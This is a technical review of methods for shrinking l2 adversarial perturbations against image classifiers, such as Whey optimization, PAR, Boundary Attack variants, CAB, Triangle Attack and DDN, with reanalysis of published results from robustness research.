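There does not seem to be a published controlled test, under the l2 norm, of norm-preserving rescaling applied after an attack succeeds and before the final boundary search. The boundary search itself is common, and *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) describes an attack that ends with one.

The closest experiment is by Zhou and colleagues, who remove parts of a finished l2 perturbation without scaling up the rest. They run Sign-OPT, which ends on the decision boundary. They then set a random group of pixel values in the perturbation to zero, record whether the label is still wrong, restore the group and try another. Under the linear model, each label shows whether the group, on balance, helped or hindered the misclassification.

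After a group of values is removed, each value in it gains a point if the label is still wrong and loses one otherwise. Gains are weighted more heavily when the removal reduced the norm a lot, and losses when it reduced the norm only a little. A binary search then finds how many of the highest-scoring values the attack can remove together.

For ImageNet, the best split of 4,000 queries was 3,000 for Sign-OPT and 1,000 for testing groups of 500 values. Each of the 150,528 values is then part of only about three tests, so the scores are rough. Even so, the median l2 norm was 4.76, compared with 5.71 when Sign-OPT used all 4,000 queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the norm was about 8% lower. These comparisons use 100 images for each attack.

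The ImageNet reduction of 17% is plausible. The combined attack left 28.6% of the pixels unchanged, and removing that share of an evenly spread perturbation lowers its norm by about 15%. The results with more queries are harder to explain. At 160,000 queries, Zhou and colleagues report a median of 0.32, compared with 1.21 for Sign-OPT, although only 10.2% of the pixels were unchanged. Removal alone could produce this gap only if those pixels had held about 93% of the squared norm, which is very unlikely for an attack that spreads its changes over the whole image. The gap more likely comes from a difference in how the two attacks were run.

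Rescaling could improve this method. The search for how many values to remove stops as soon as the label becomes correct, even if the remaining perturbation would work better at a higher strength, as it does in the four-block example.

To measure how much rescaling helps on real networks, researchers would need to compare it with boundary search alone and with removal alone, starting each method from the same adversarial examples and giving each the same number of queries. They should also include a random mask, because a shuffled map produced about two fifths of the improvement in Shirian and Vadaei's experiment.

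## How are single pixels trimmed once the attack has succeeded?

A block can contain both useful and useless changes, so an attacker can often shrink a perturbation further by trimming its individual entries, each of which is the change to one colour value at one pixel. A 224 × 224 colour image has far too many entries to test one by one with a few hundred queries, so trimming methods differ mainly in how they choose which entries to test and how many they test at once.

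### Whey optimization

Whey optimization is the last stage of Curls & Whey, an attack by Shi and colleagues that follows the gradients of a substitute model and then runs boundary search. Whey itself needs only labels from the attacked classifier. It works in two passes:

1. List the distinct values in the perturbation, from the largest absolute value down.
2. Halve every entry that has the first value on the list and send the image to the classifier. If the label is correct, undo the halving. Go on to the next value until the list or the first pass's queries run out.
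3. Set each entry to zero with probability 0.01 and send the image. If the label is correct, undo the change. Repeat with a new random choice until the second pass's queries run out.

Large entries come first because halving an entry v lowers its square from v² to v²/4, a reduction of 3v²/4. Halving a change of 8 grey levels therefore reduces the squared l2 norm sixteen times as much as halving a change of 2. Each query halves a whole group, so the reduction also depends on how many entries the group contains.

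| Value (grey levels) | Entries | Squared norm saved per entry | Saved by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 48 | 480 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | 720 |
| 2 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.75 | 225 |

In this example, Whey starts with the group of 8s, although the 4s and the 2s would each save more. If the entries follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the group that saves most lies near 1.4σ, and the few largest entries save little. An attacker could sort the groups by their total squared norm instead, which takes no queries.

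Halvings can also build on each other. If the first query succeeds, the ten 8s become 4s and join the next group. The second query then halves all 70 entries in that group from 4 to 2, which reduces the squared l2 norm by 840.

Whey groups entries by value, regardless of their position in the image. A change of +4 in the sky and a change of +4 on a bird's head belong to the same group, so the attacker keeps or halves both. The first pass therefore does not use the fact that neighbouring pixels often matter together, and a failed test does not show where the sensitive pixels are.

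Grouping by value works only if many entries share exactly the same value, as they do when the attacker rounds the perturbation to whole grey levels. Without rounding, nearly every entry would form its own group, so 40 queries could halve only about 40 of the 12,288 entries in a 64 × 64 colour image.

### When is halving better than removal?

Let r be a small group's share of the total effect divided by its share of the squared norm. In the linear model, removing the group helps only if r is below about 0.5, as with small blocks. Halving the group's values helps if r is below 0.75, and helps more than removing the group if r is above 0.25.

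Whey doesn't strengthen the other entries, so like PAR it needs a surplus before it can weaken a useful group.

By the same rule, starting with the largest entries is a poor choice if the perturbation already follows the attacked classifier's own gradient, because r is then 1 in every group and no halving is worthwhile. This fits the finding that Whey hardly helped in most white-box tests. Gradients from a substitute model, however, match the attacked classifier's only roughly, so some large entries are likely to be useless.

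### How much did Whey remove?

Shi and colleagues measured the stages on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64 pixels. They computed gradients on one network, Inception-ResNet v2, and attacked another, Inception v3.

| Stages used | Median l2 distance | Mean l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps only | 1.3138 | 2.3154 |
| With boundary search | 1.1111 | 1.9039 |
| With halving by value | 0.9354 | 1.4723 |
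| With random removal | 0.8431 | 1.3437 |

The two passes of Whey together lowered the median by 24% and the mean by 29%. The complete attack used 200 queries per image: 120 for the gradient steps and boundary search, and 40 for each pass of Whey. For larger ImageNet images, the budget was 580 queries, including 200 for the first pass and 100 for the second.

These numbers also indicate how often the tests succeeded. The first pass cut the median norm by 16%, or 29% in squared norm. Halving entries that hold about 39% of the squared norm would give the same reduction. In the second pass, each successful random removal cuts the squared norm by about 1%, so the 10% fall in the median norm requires about 21 successes in 40 attempts. About half of the random groups of some 120 entries could therefore be zeroed, so much of the perturbation was still useless or harmful to the attack after the first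 pass.

Some of this reduction may have come from stopping the boundary search early. The search used only two steps, which locate the boundary to within a quarter of the perturbation's length, so Whey could have started with excess perturbation that a longer search would have removed. Shi and colleagues varied the number of steps and judged a small number sufficient. But if those tests included Whey, it could have removed the excess that a short search left, making a longer search look unnecessary.

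The table also doesn't show that every row had the same number of queries, but the main comparison gives the attacks roughly equal query budgets. For the same two networks, the attack had a median of 1.1325 without Whey and 0.8431 with it, so Whey's benefit is unlikely to have come only from extra queries.

### Resetting one pixel at a time

The pointwise attack in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* turns random pixels black or white until the classifier is wrong. It then goes through the changed pixels one at a time, restoring each to its original value if the label stays wrong, and repeats these passes until it can't restore any more. PAR doesn't retry a failed block until the next block size, whereas the pointwise attack retries failed pixels on later passes, when there may be more surplus.

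When the attack stops, restoring any one of the remaining perturbed pixels would make it fail. In a linear classifier, this means that each pixel's effect is larger than the surplus, so no group of pixels can be restored either. In a deep network, interactions may still allow two pixels to be restored together when neither can be restored alone, and as with blocks, the final set can depend on the order in which pixels are tested.

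One pass takes one query per changed pixel, which is at most 784 queries on MNIST and 50,176 on a 224 × 224 image. The resulting perturbation tends to have a large l2 norm for its number of pixels, because the attack never reduces the size of a change it keeps. For example, k white pixels on a black background have an l2 norm of √k.

The same paper describes a trimming step for classifiers that first turn every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5. The step needs no queries, but only because the attacker knows which part of each change the classifier ignores. If the perturbed pixel is on the same side of the threshold as the original, the attacker restores the original value. Otherwise, the attacker moves the pixel back to the threshold. For example, a black pixel that the attack turned white goes from 1 to 0.5, which cuts its contribution to the squared l2 norm by three quarters and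 leaves the black-and-white image unchanged.

An attacker with access to gradients can reoptimise the remaining pixels after each removal. The l0 attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* repeatedly runs an l2 attack, finds pixels with little effect on the output, and fixes them at their original values. Each new run can adjust the remaining pixels to make up for the lost effect. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this took about as long as a single l2 attack, but it was much slower on ImageNet.

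### Greedy reduction

In *Greedy Fool* (2020), Dong, Chen and colleagues also use a white-box attack, but they first build up a small set of pixels and then reduce it. The first stage adds the pixels with the largest gradients until the label changes. The second stage works as follows:

1. Pick the pixel with the smallest perturbation among those not yet marked as necessary, and set its perturbation to zero.
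2. Rescale the remaining perturbation to a series of strengths, up to the limit on each pixel, and test them all.
3. If any of them fools the classifier, keep the weakest one that does. Otherwise, put the pixel back and mark it as necessary.

Rescaling lets the attack remove a pixel even if the others have to become stronger to compensate. Whey and the pointwise attack would reject such a removal. Trying several strengths adds little time because the network can process the images in one batch, but each image would count as a separate query in a black-box attack.

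On ImageNet, with changes limited to 10 grey levels, the reduction stage lowered the mean number of changed pixels from 537 to 427 and the median from 188 to 161. In the version that also steers changes away from conspicuous places, the mean fell by only 9%, from 607 to 552. These tests do not show how much the l2 norm changed. Removing the smallest changes reduces the squared norm the least, and strengthening the others can increase it.

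The size of a change is also only a rough guide to its effect. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack that ranks pixels by measured effect instead. The attacked networks process binary frames from cameras that record changes in brightness. During the attack, the attacker measures how much flipping a pixel changes the loss, then sorts the flipped pixels from smallest effect to largest. A binary search finds how many of them can be restored to their original values, starting with those that have the smallest effect. For about 390 pixels, this takes around nine tests, compared with 390 if each pixel is tested separately.

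On 100 recordings from CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera dataset, the reduction stage lowered the median number of changed pixels from 389.5 to 351.5. Every change has size 1, so the l2 norm is the square root of the number of changes, and a 10% drop in that number lowers the norm by only about 5%. The binary search stops at the first pixel whose removal restores the correct label, even if some later pixels could still be removed.

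### Choosing pixels with a trained network

An attacker can also search for useless pixels in advance. Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack with Fewer Pixels*, train a network to predict which pixels of an image are vulnerable. Their method can trim the perturbations of any attack that changes all or most pixels.

The network is a U-Net, a type often used to divide images into regions. It takes the original image and returns a vulnerability map, which sets the probability of drawing each pixel. For an image with N pixels and a chosen share β, the method makes βN draws, rounded up. It keeps the perturbation unchanged at every pixel drawn at least once and sets the rest to zero. Because the same pixel can be drawn more than once, β is an upper limit on the share of pixels kept.

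The U-Net learns to make the classifier assign the trimmed image the same probabilities as the untrimmed adversarial example. Random draws have no useful gradient, so Zhao and colleagues replace them with a smooth approximation during training. The attacker needs the classifier's gradients to train the U-Net, but trimming a new image takes only one pass through it.

The main example is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56. With β = 0.3, the mean l2 distance fell from 1.27 to 0.70, while the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images stayed the same, close to zero. The new distance is 55% of the original, as it would be after keeping any 30% of equally large changes, since √0.3 is about 0.55. The fall in the norm therefore followed from the number of pixels removed, and the map was useful for finding a 30% that was enough to fool the classifier.

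A distance of 0.70 is still fairly large for CIFAR-10, where HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median of 0.559 after 1,000 queries on another network. AutoAttack could change each value by up to 0.03 and wasn't designed to stay close to the decision boundary, so its perturbations were probably much larger than necessary. Boundary search alone might have reduced them by more than the map did, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

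Zhao and colleagues instead compare their method with attacks designed to change few pixels. On the same network, trimming a simpler gradient attack gave a distance of 0.57, compared with 1.24 to 5.53 for three of these sparse attacks. On ImageNet it gave 3.70, compared with 8.30 and 9.15, and took 0.06 seconds per image instead of 33 seconds or more. The times include the original attack and the trimming, but apparently not training the U-Net. On MNIST, however, the best sparse attack had a smaller distance than the trimmed attack, 3.59 compared with 3.97.

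### Why can fewer changed pixels mean a larger l2 norm?

The sparse attacks had larger l2 norms in most of these comparisons, although they usually changed fewer pixels. A linear classifier with four pixel values shows why. Its gradients are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the label changes once the perturbation's total effect reaches 0.6. The table gives the smallest successful perturbation when the attacker may change only the most sensitive values.

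| Values changed | Largest change | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Trimming pixels lowers the l2 norm if the starting perturbation contains enough unnecessary change. Once the perturbation has the smallest l2 norm at which the attack still succeeds, removing any useful entry can only raise the norm, because the other entries must change more to compensate.

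Dong and colleagues report a similar pattern on ImageNet, where they varied the limit on the change to each pixel value.

| Limit (grey levels) | Pixels changed | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 222.5 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 472 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 1,121 | 0.28 |

The attack with the fewest changed pixels had an l2 norm more than nine times that of the attack with the most. In the same test, Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack changed 26,943 pixels and had a norm of 0.46, larger than the 0.28 in the last row, where only 1,121 pixels changed. An l2 attack that may change every pixel could also produce that smaller perturbation, so its run must have stopped far from the best solution. The comparison therefore doesn't show that restricting an attack to a few pixels lowers the minimum norm.

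The attack by Zhou and colleagues, which trims a perturbation from Sign-OPT, shows how the benefit of trimming declines as the starting perturbation improves.

| Dataset and queries | Median l2, Sign-OPT alone | Median l2 with trimming | Pixels left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,000 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 46.9% |
| MNIST, 8,000 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 39.0% |
| MNIST, 14,000 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 33.8% |
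| CIFAR-10, 8,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 12,000 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 7.5% |

At 14,000 queries on MNIST, trimming left 30% of the pixels unchanged but lowered the median l2 norm by only 1%. Trimming takes queries away from Sign-OPT, and the removed entries probably contained little of the squared norm by then. When the total was 4,000 queries, shifting more from Sign-OPT to trimming left more pixels unchanged but eventually raised the l2 norm. An attacker who wants the smallest l2 norm should therefore stop trimming earlier than one who wants the fewest changed pixels.

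The order of trimming also depends on whether the goal is to lower the l2 norm or the l0 norm. Reducing an entry of size v by a small amount t lowers the squared l2 norm by about 2vt, so trimming large entries helps most. The l0 norm falls only when an entry reaches zero, so it is easier to start with small entries, which are likely to have the least effect.

Reducing the size of an entry by a given amount lowers the l1 norm equally, whichever entry it is. Accordingly, the projection that Shirian and colleagues use subtracts one fixed amount from the size of every entry and sets entries smaller than that amount to zero, apart from adjustments for the limits on pixel values. For example, subtracting 0.1 turns the perturbation (0.3, 0.1, 0.05) into (0.2, 0, 0). The projection gives the closest perturbation within the l1 budget, but it does not depend on which entries fool the classifier. Shirian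 and colleagues therefore apply it during the attack, not afterwards.

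## What do random steps along the decision boundary add?

Removing blocks and trimming pixels can only reduce the perturbation, so they stop once every further cut restores the correct label. A random step can also add perturbation. If the addition pushes the image further towards the wrong label, the attacker can then lower the norm without restoring the correct one. The Boundary Attack repeats such steps thousands of times and needs only the model's predicted labels.

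### One step of the Boundary Attack

Let x' be the current adversarial example, z its perturbation and r the l2 norm of z. Brendel and colleagues build each step in four parts:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution and scale the whole list to length δr.
2. Add it to x', then move the result back onto the sphere of radius r around the original image.
3. Move towards the original by a distance of εr.
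4. Keep the new image if its label is wrong, and otherwise return to x'.

Shi and colleagues, who developed PAR, write the update in one line and leave out the second part:

x'_new = x' + δ·η/‖η‖₂ + ε·(x − x')/‖x − x'‖₂, with η ~ N(0, I).

The sideways step size δ starts at 0.1, and the size of the step towards the original image, ε, starts at 0.003. If these are fractions of the perturbation's length r, as in the original attack, the return to the sphere of radius r after the sideways step is essential. Without it, the perturbation would grow, because a sideways step of 10% lengthens it by about 0.5% and the step towards the original image shortens it by only 0.3%.

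Brendel and colleagues adjust both step sizes as the attack runs. They first test the sideways step alone. About half of these tests should keep the wrong label near a flat boundary, so they shrink δ if far fewer do and enlarge it otherwise. They adjust ε in the same way, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

If each successful step shrinks the norm by 0.3%, halving it takes about 230 successful steps. Removing one of 16 equal blocks, as PAR does in its first round, lowers the norm by 3.2% in a single query.

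### Why do equal steps stall?

According to Shi and colleagues, sensitivity varies across the image, so most further steps fail once the most sensitive blocks can't lose any more perturbation, and the useless perturbation elsewhere remains.

The linear model gives a second reason, which applies even if all blocks are equally sensitive. Suppose x' lies exactly on the decision boundary. With the step sizes above, the return to the sphere and the move towards the original cost about 0.8% of the perturbation's effect, and the random part has to replace it. As a share of the effect, what the random part adds has a standard deviation of roughly

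δ·(r/R)/√d,

where R is the robust radius and d the number of pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this is 0.77% when r is 30 times R, and about 15% of steps succeed. When r is 10 times R, it is 0.26%, and only one step in a thousand succeeds.

Smaller steps succeed more often but gain less each time. If the attacker always chose the best step sizes, this model predicts about 9,000 queries to get from a distant start to 10 times the robust radius, 260,000 to reach twice the radius, and 1.2 million to reach 1.2 times. The last figure equals Brendel and colleagues' count for ResNet-50, where their median distance ended about 15% above DeepFool's. The match is partly luck, because the model ignores curvature and the extra queries for testing sideways steps.

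In this model, success depends on the length of the gradient, not on how it is spread over the image, so uneven sensitivity doesn't explain why steps that treat all pixels equally become slow. It does determine how much the attacker can gain by varying the step size across pixels. If a tenth of the pixels held all the sensitivity, random steps confined to those pixels would make progress about ten times as fast.

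### Regional masks

The attacker doesn't know which pixels those are. The Biased Boundary Attack, which Brunner, Diehl and colleagues introduced in *Guessing Smart*, uses the size of the current perturbation as a guess. At every step it computes

M = |x' − x| and η_biased = (M ⊙ η)/‖M ⊙ η‖₂,

which enlarges the random change where the perturbation is already large and keeps the step's total length.

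The reasoning behind the mask comes from targeted attacks, which start from a photograph with the desired label. If that photograph and the original image both have a grey sky at the top, perturbing the sky only creates differences that the attack must remove later.

The mask should help when the perturbation is larger where the classifier is more sensitive. Suppose the gradient is 3 at every value in one half of the image and 1 at every value in the other. If the perturbation is twice as large in the sensitive half, the linear model predicts that masked steps make progress 1.48 times as fast as equal ones. If it is twice as large in the other half, masked steps are about half as fast as equal ones. The size of fresh random noise is unrelated to sensitivity, so the mask should make little difference there.

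Brunner and colleagues tested the mask in targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. They counted an attack as successful once the l2 distance fell below 25.89, which corresponds to a typical change of about 13 grey levels per value.

| Random steps | Success at 1,000 queries | Success at 5,000 | Success at 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| Masked | 4% | 22% | 44% |
| Smooth patterns | 8% | 31% | 57% |
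| Smooth patterns, masked | 9% | 46% | 80% |

The smooth patterns are Perlin noise, which is used in computer graphics to make natural-looking textures. They helped more than the mask did, but the two worked well together. The mask cut the median number of queries until success from 10,826 to 5,485. Gradients from a substitute model raised the final success rate from 80% to 85%. The mask made almost no difference in the first 1,000 queries, so it offers little to an attacker limited to that many. The threshold also allows visible changes, so the experiment is better evidence about early progress than about the smallest reachable norm.

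### Customized Adversarial Boundary

Shi, Han and Tian (2020), in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, take the idea further with the Customized Adversarial Boundary attack (CAB). It draws the random step from

η ~ N(−(1/K)·Ση̃_j, diag(z_i²)),

where η̃_1 to η̃_K are the draws that have failed since the last success. The standard deviation at each pixel value is the size of the current perturbation there. (The introduction says that the variance should be proportional to this size, but the formulas use the standard deviation.) Multiplying standard normal noise by |z_i| gives exactly this distribution, so CAB's variance rule is the regional mask in another form.

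The new image is

x'_new = x' + T ⊙ (δ_s·η/‖η‖₂ − ε_s·z/‖z‖₂).

T is 1 for the 20% of pixel values with the largest perturbation and 0 for the rest, so CAB doesn't alter the smaller perturbations. After each success, it shrinks both step sizes by 1% and clears the list of failed draws.

Shi, Han and Tian derive the variance rule by asking which random steps point most directly back towards the original image. They conclude that standard deviations proportional to |z_i| are best, but their own example shows this isn't quite right. For the perturbation (3, 1), they consider only steps that reduce the norm. With equal variances, on average 64% of such a step's length points towards the original. This rises to 80% with proportional standard deviations, but to 95% if only the first value changes. The derivation also leaves out the classifier. The step that points most directly at the original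 is the one boundary search takes, and it makes no further progress once the example is on the boundary. The rule is better understood as a guess about sensitivity, like the mask.

The shifted mean implements Brendel and colleagues' suggestion to learn from past successes and failures. A failed step probably pushed towards the correct label, so its reverse is slightly more likely to push towards the wrong one. The benefit is small because most random directions fail. If 16% of ordinary steps succeed in the linear model, using the failures can raise this to at most 24%.

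The ablation on Tiny-ImageNet gives these l2 distances:

| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Starting perturbation | 0.496 | 2.066 |
| Variance from the perturbation | 0.314 | 1.275 |
| Variance and shrinking steps | 0.293 | 1.264 |
| Variance and failed queries | 0.304 | 1.236 |
| All three | 0.269 | 1.202 |

The version with only the variance rule achieves 80% of the total reduction in the median. Some of that reduction can't be credited to the rule, because ordinary random steps would also have reduced the norm, and the table has no row for equal variances to show by how much. Failed queries lower the median by 3% without shrinking steps and by 8% with them.

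The main experiment includes the ordinary Boundary Attack, whose random steps treat all entries equally. The experiment starts from perturbations made with a substitute model's gradients and allows 300 queries. Over 12 pairs of different ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack lowered the median norm by 2% to 14%, while CAB lowered it by 17% to 40%. Whey optimization, which trims the perturbation by halving or zeroing groups of entries, also beat the Boundary Attack on all 12 pairs and on the 12 Tiny-ImageNet pairs. With so few queries, CAB's shaped random steps worked better than trimming.

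When the starting perturbation came from the attacked ImageNet network's own gradients, the Boundary Attack ended with norms 1% to 4% smaller than CAB's. But CAB kept its lead on small images when the starting perturbation was random noise. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the median norm from 8.43 to 5.41, while the Boundary Attack reduced it to 6.69. Random noise gives no information about sensitivity, so the match between perturbation and gradient can't fully explain CAB's advantage.

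### Starting from PAR

PAR can provide a more informative starting point because it removes the perturbation from blocks where it isn't needed to keep the image misclassified. Shi and colleagues started seven decision-based attacks from PAR's result. The table shows the l2 distances on vit_s16 for ILSVRC-2012, where PAR alone had a median of 15.10 and a mean of 30.75.

| Attack | Median alone | Median after PAR | Mean alone | Mean after PAR |
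|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 21.52 | 11.09 | 36.53 | 27.81 |
| CAB | 18.69 | 6.19 | 44.85 | 24.96 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 13.86 | 8.83 | 28.36 | 25.29 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 24.21 | 11.50 | 37.96 | 27.54 |
| SurFree | 15.88 | 9.79 | 32.09 | 26.32 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 65.81 | 14.55 | 67.41 | 30.05 |
| Sign-OPT | 83.47 | 14.23 | 83.78 | 28.78 |

The Evolutionary Attack samples its random steps at a lower resolution, and SurFree searches along circular arcs around the original image. Both improve on PAR's result. HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT barely improve on it, probably because they use many queries to estimate each direction. Liu and colleagues give 200 sampled directions as typical for one Sign-OPT estimate, so 1,000 queries would allow at most five estimates.

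CAB benefits most from running after PAR. Alone, it is only slightly ahead of the Boundary Attack at the median and behind it on the mean, but after PAR its median is little more than half as large. The variance rule may explain this. In a block that PAR has emptied, z is zero and so is CAB's variance, so all of CAB's random steps go into the remaining blocks, which cover at most about 12% of the image on vit_s16. The Boundary Attack spreads its steps over every pixel and puts noise back into the emptied blocks. CAB can't restore a block that PAR has removed, even if that block would be useful at low strength.

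A smaller test on another transformer, r_ti_16, supports this explanation. Each combination had 1,000 queries, with 50 for finding the starting noise, 60 for PAR and 890 for the second attack. The reported rates imply that, after PAR, the Boundary Attack lowered the norm by about 1.4 and CAB lowered it by about 4.3, though rounding could put each figure off by up to 0.5. PAR followed by CAB took 70 seconds, compared with 36 for CAB alone, even though PAR is supposed to add no computation.

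The benefit is not limited to transformers. On the convolutional ResNet-101, PAR lowered the median from 16.25 to 7.29 for the Boundary Attack and from 11.20 to 4.73 for CAB. SurFree is the exception, since its median got slightly worse in three cases:

| Dataset and classifier | Median alone | Median after PAR | Mean alone | Mean after PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 1.233 | 1.171 |
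| ImageNet-21k, vit_b16 | 3.343 | 3.412 | 9.349 | 8.187 |
| ImageNet-21k, r_ti_16 | 0.949 | 1.008 | 2.250 | 1.912 |

The means still fell in all three, so PAR helped on images where SurFree had left a large perturbation. On typical images, SurFree already did well enough that the queries used for PAR brought no benefit.

Shi and colleagues don't state a query limit for their main tables. They give a limit of 1,000 for their tests of block size and for r_ti_16, and 3,000 for curves that follow the norm over time. The block-size test and the main results both combine PAR with the Boundary Attack on vit_s16, but the block-size test reached a median of 8.62 and a mean of 17.08, compared with 11.09 and 27.81 in the main results. The two tests must have used different images or different numbers of queries.

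A few entries are also hard to believe. On ImageNet-21k, six attacks on the hybrid network r50_s32 have the same median after PAR, 2.218. On another transformer, Sign-OPT raises the median from 15.90 after PAR to 16.48, which can't happen if the attacker keeps the closest example found. The general pattern holds across 18 networks and doesn't depend on these entries, but small differences between attacks deserve little weight.

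Shi and colleagues did not combine PAR with other attacks in their targeted test. PAR reached a median of 39.8 in that test, and the best of the five other attacks, the Boundary Attack, reached 52.6.

### Is it worth returning to the boundary?

Many later attacks run a boundary search after every step so that the next step starts exactly on the decision boundary. A precise search on a 224 × 224 colour image takes 26 queries, so 1,000 queries allow only 38 searches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Triangle Attack* that most of these queries are unnecessary.

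Their attack treats the original image, the current adversarial example and the next one as the corners of a triangle. Let β be the angle at the original and α the angle at the new example. By the law of sines, the new distance is

r·sin(α + β)/sin α.

The attack picks a random plane through the original and the current example, tries a small β on both sides and discards the plane if neither image fools the classifier. Otherwise it searches for a larger β that still fools the classifier. With α at 90° and β at 30°, the perturbation becomes 13% shorter. The attack raises α slightly after a success and lowers it by a smaller amount after a failure. It never checks how far the new example lies past the boundary.

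To test this choice, Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a binary search back to the boundary after each triangle. Within 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded most often without the search, and less often as the search became more precise. The drop was clearest at the strictest distance limit, which allowed a typical change per pixel of 1% of the pixel range.

This result applies to an attack that doesn't need to be on the boundary, unlike attacks that estimate the boundary's orientation, which must be there because labels only vary close to it. Triangle Attack's advantage also fades with more queries. On a ResNet-18, its success rate at the strictest limit never exceeded about 60%, even with up to 10,000 queries. When the researchers switched to estimating the boundary's orientation after 2,000 queries, the combination reached 95% with 7,000 queries, compared with 92% with 9,000 for the best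 existing attack. Skipping the return to the boundary therefore helps early on, while the steps are still large.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) notes that attacks that search over directions also need many queries to find the exact distance to the boundary along each direction. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these searches by testing two directions at the same distance, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where either one reaches the boundary.

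### Changing blocks when progress stops

Sometimes more queries don't help. In *BOSH* (2019), about 400 runs of Sign-OPT against an MNIST network, each from a different random start, converged to distances between 1.36 and 1.55. Brendel and colleagues found a milder version of this when ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one image ended in two groups of solutions at similar distances.

In targeted attacks the problem can be much worse. *RamBoAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2021) defines a hard case as a pair of original and starting images for which an attack can't get below a given distance within its query limit. On CIFAR-10, with a distance of 0.9 and a limit of 50,000 queries, the paper found hard cases for the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack. In one of them, where a car had to be classified as a dog, even 100,000 queries brought no further progress. The starting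 image also mattered, and an image that suited the Boundary Attack did not suit the other two.

Vo and colleagues suspect that changing the whole image at once is part of the cause. The finished perturbations covered the entire image and still showed outlines from the starting photograph. The estimated direction also becomes unreliable near a local minimum, because the gradient is small there. When direction estimates stop helping, their attack therefore switches to changing small blocks, about the size of the filters in a convolutional network. Unlike PAR, it can change a block without restoring the original pixels there. Vo and colleagues report lower distances for the same number of queries and less dependence on the starting photograph. The attack still uses direction estimates in its other stages because they need fewer queries when they work.

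## When does shrinking afterwards beat a better attack from the start?

Shrinking a finished perturbation is most likely to help when the attacker sees only labels, starts far from the original image and has few queries. An attack that uses exact gradients to minimise the l2 norm directly usually leaves little to remove. To find out whether shrinking helps in a particular case, researchers have to run the same attack with and without the shrinking step, using the same classifier, images, starting point and total number of queries.

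The query condition matters most, because every query spent on shrinking is one that the main attack can't use. Suppose the norm falls in proportion to q^(−a), where q is the number of queries. An attacker who diverts a share t of the queries to shrinking stops the main attack early, with a norm (1 − t)^(−a) times as large. Shrinking pays only if it then removes more than

1 − (1 − t)^a

of the norm. HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance fell from 2.30 at 5,000 queries to 0.84 at 20,000, which gives an a of about 0.73. Diverting 10% of the queries would have to cut the norm by more than 7%. Sign-OPT on MNIST was barely improving between 8,000 and 14,000 queries, so a is about 0.14 and a cut of 1.5% would be enough. A stalled attack is easy to improve on, provided that it stalled with useless perturbation still in place.

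Few published comparisons come close to meeting all the conditions.

| Comparison | Queries | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Curls with and without Whey | roughly equal | random noise in the gradient steps |
| Sign-OPT with and without trimming | equal | 100 images, implausible results in the longest runs |
| Boundary Attack with and without PAR, one transformer | 1,000 each | only rounded rates of reduction |
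| Seven attacks with and without PAR, main tables | limit not stated | can't rule out extra queries |

Among comparisons with a stated query budget, the one by Shi and colleagues covers the most network pairs. Their attack combines gradient steps, called Curls, with a trimming step called Whey. When they computed gradients on one Tiny-ImageNet network and attacked another, adding Whey lowered the median distance for all 12 pairs, by 5% to 27%. Trimming was therefore a better use of the last queries than more gradient steps, at least when the gradients came from a network other than the one attacked.

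### Minimising the norm directly

An attacker with exact gradients can minimise the norm while searching for an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack minimises the squared norm plus a constant times a penalty for a correct label. The constant has to be large enough to change the label, but not so large that the perturbation is larger than necessary. Rony and colleagues found that the best constant for MNIST images ranged from 2^(−11) to 2^5, so the attack has to repeat its optimisation with many values.

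Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), doesn't need this constant. It keeps a perturbation z and a radius ε, which starts at 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, scale it to a chosen step length and add it to z.
2. If the current image fools the classifier, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale z to length ε, add it to the original image, clip the result to the valid range and round it to whole grey levels.

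DDN's step length falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run, so the direction changes less and less. After the last step, DDN returns the closest adversarial example it found.

DDN therefore shrinks the perturbation each time the attack succeeds, as a boundary search would. If a shrink makes the label correct again, the next gradient step can turn the perturbation in a better direction and restore the wrong label at the smaller norm, whereas PAR and Whey have to undo the shrink.

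These are the results for 1,000 ImageNet images and an Inception v3 network:

| Attack | Success rate | Median l2 | Mean l2 | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 100% | 0.398 | 0.469 | 21,309 |
| Carlini–Wagner, at most 100 steps | 100% | 0.959 | 0.986 | 48 |
| DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.266 | 0.380 | 41 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.323 | 0.383 | 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.319 | 0.362 | 1,000 |

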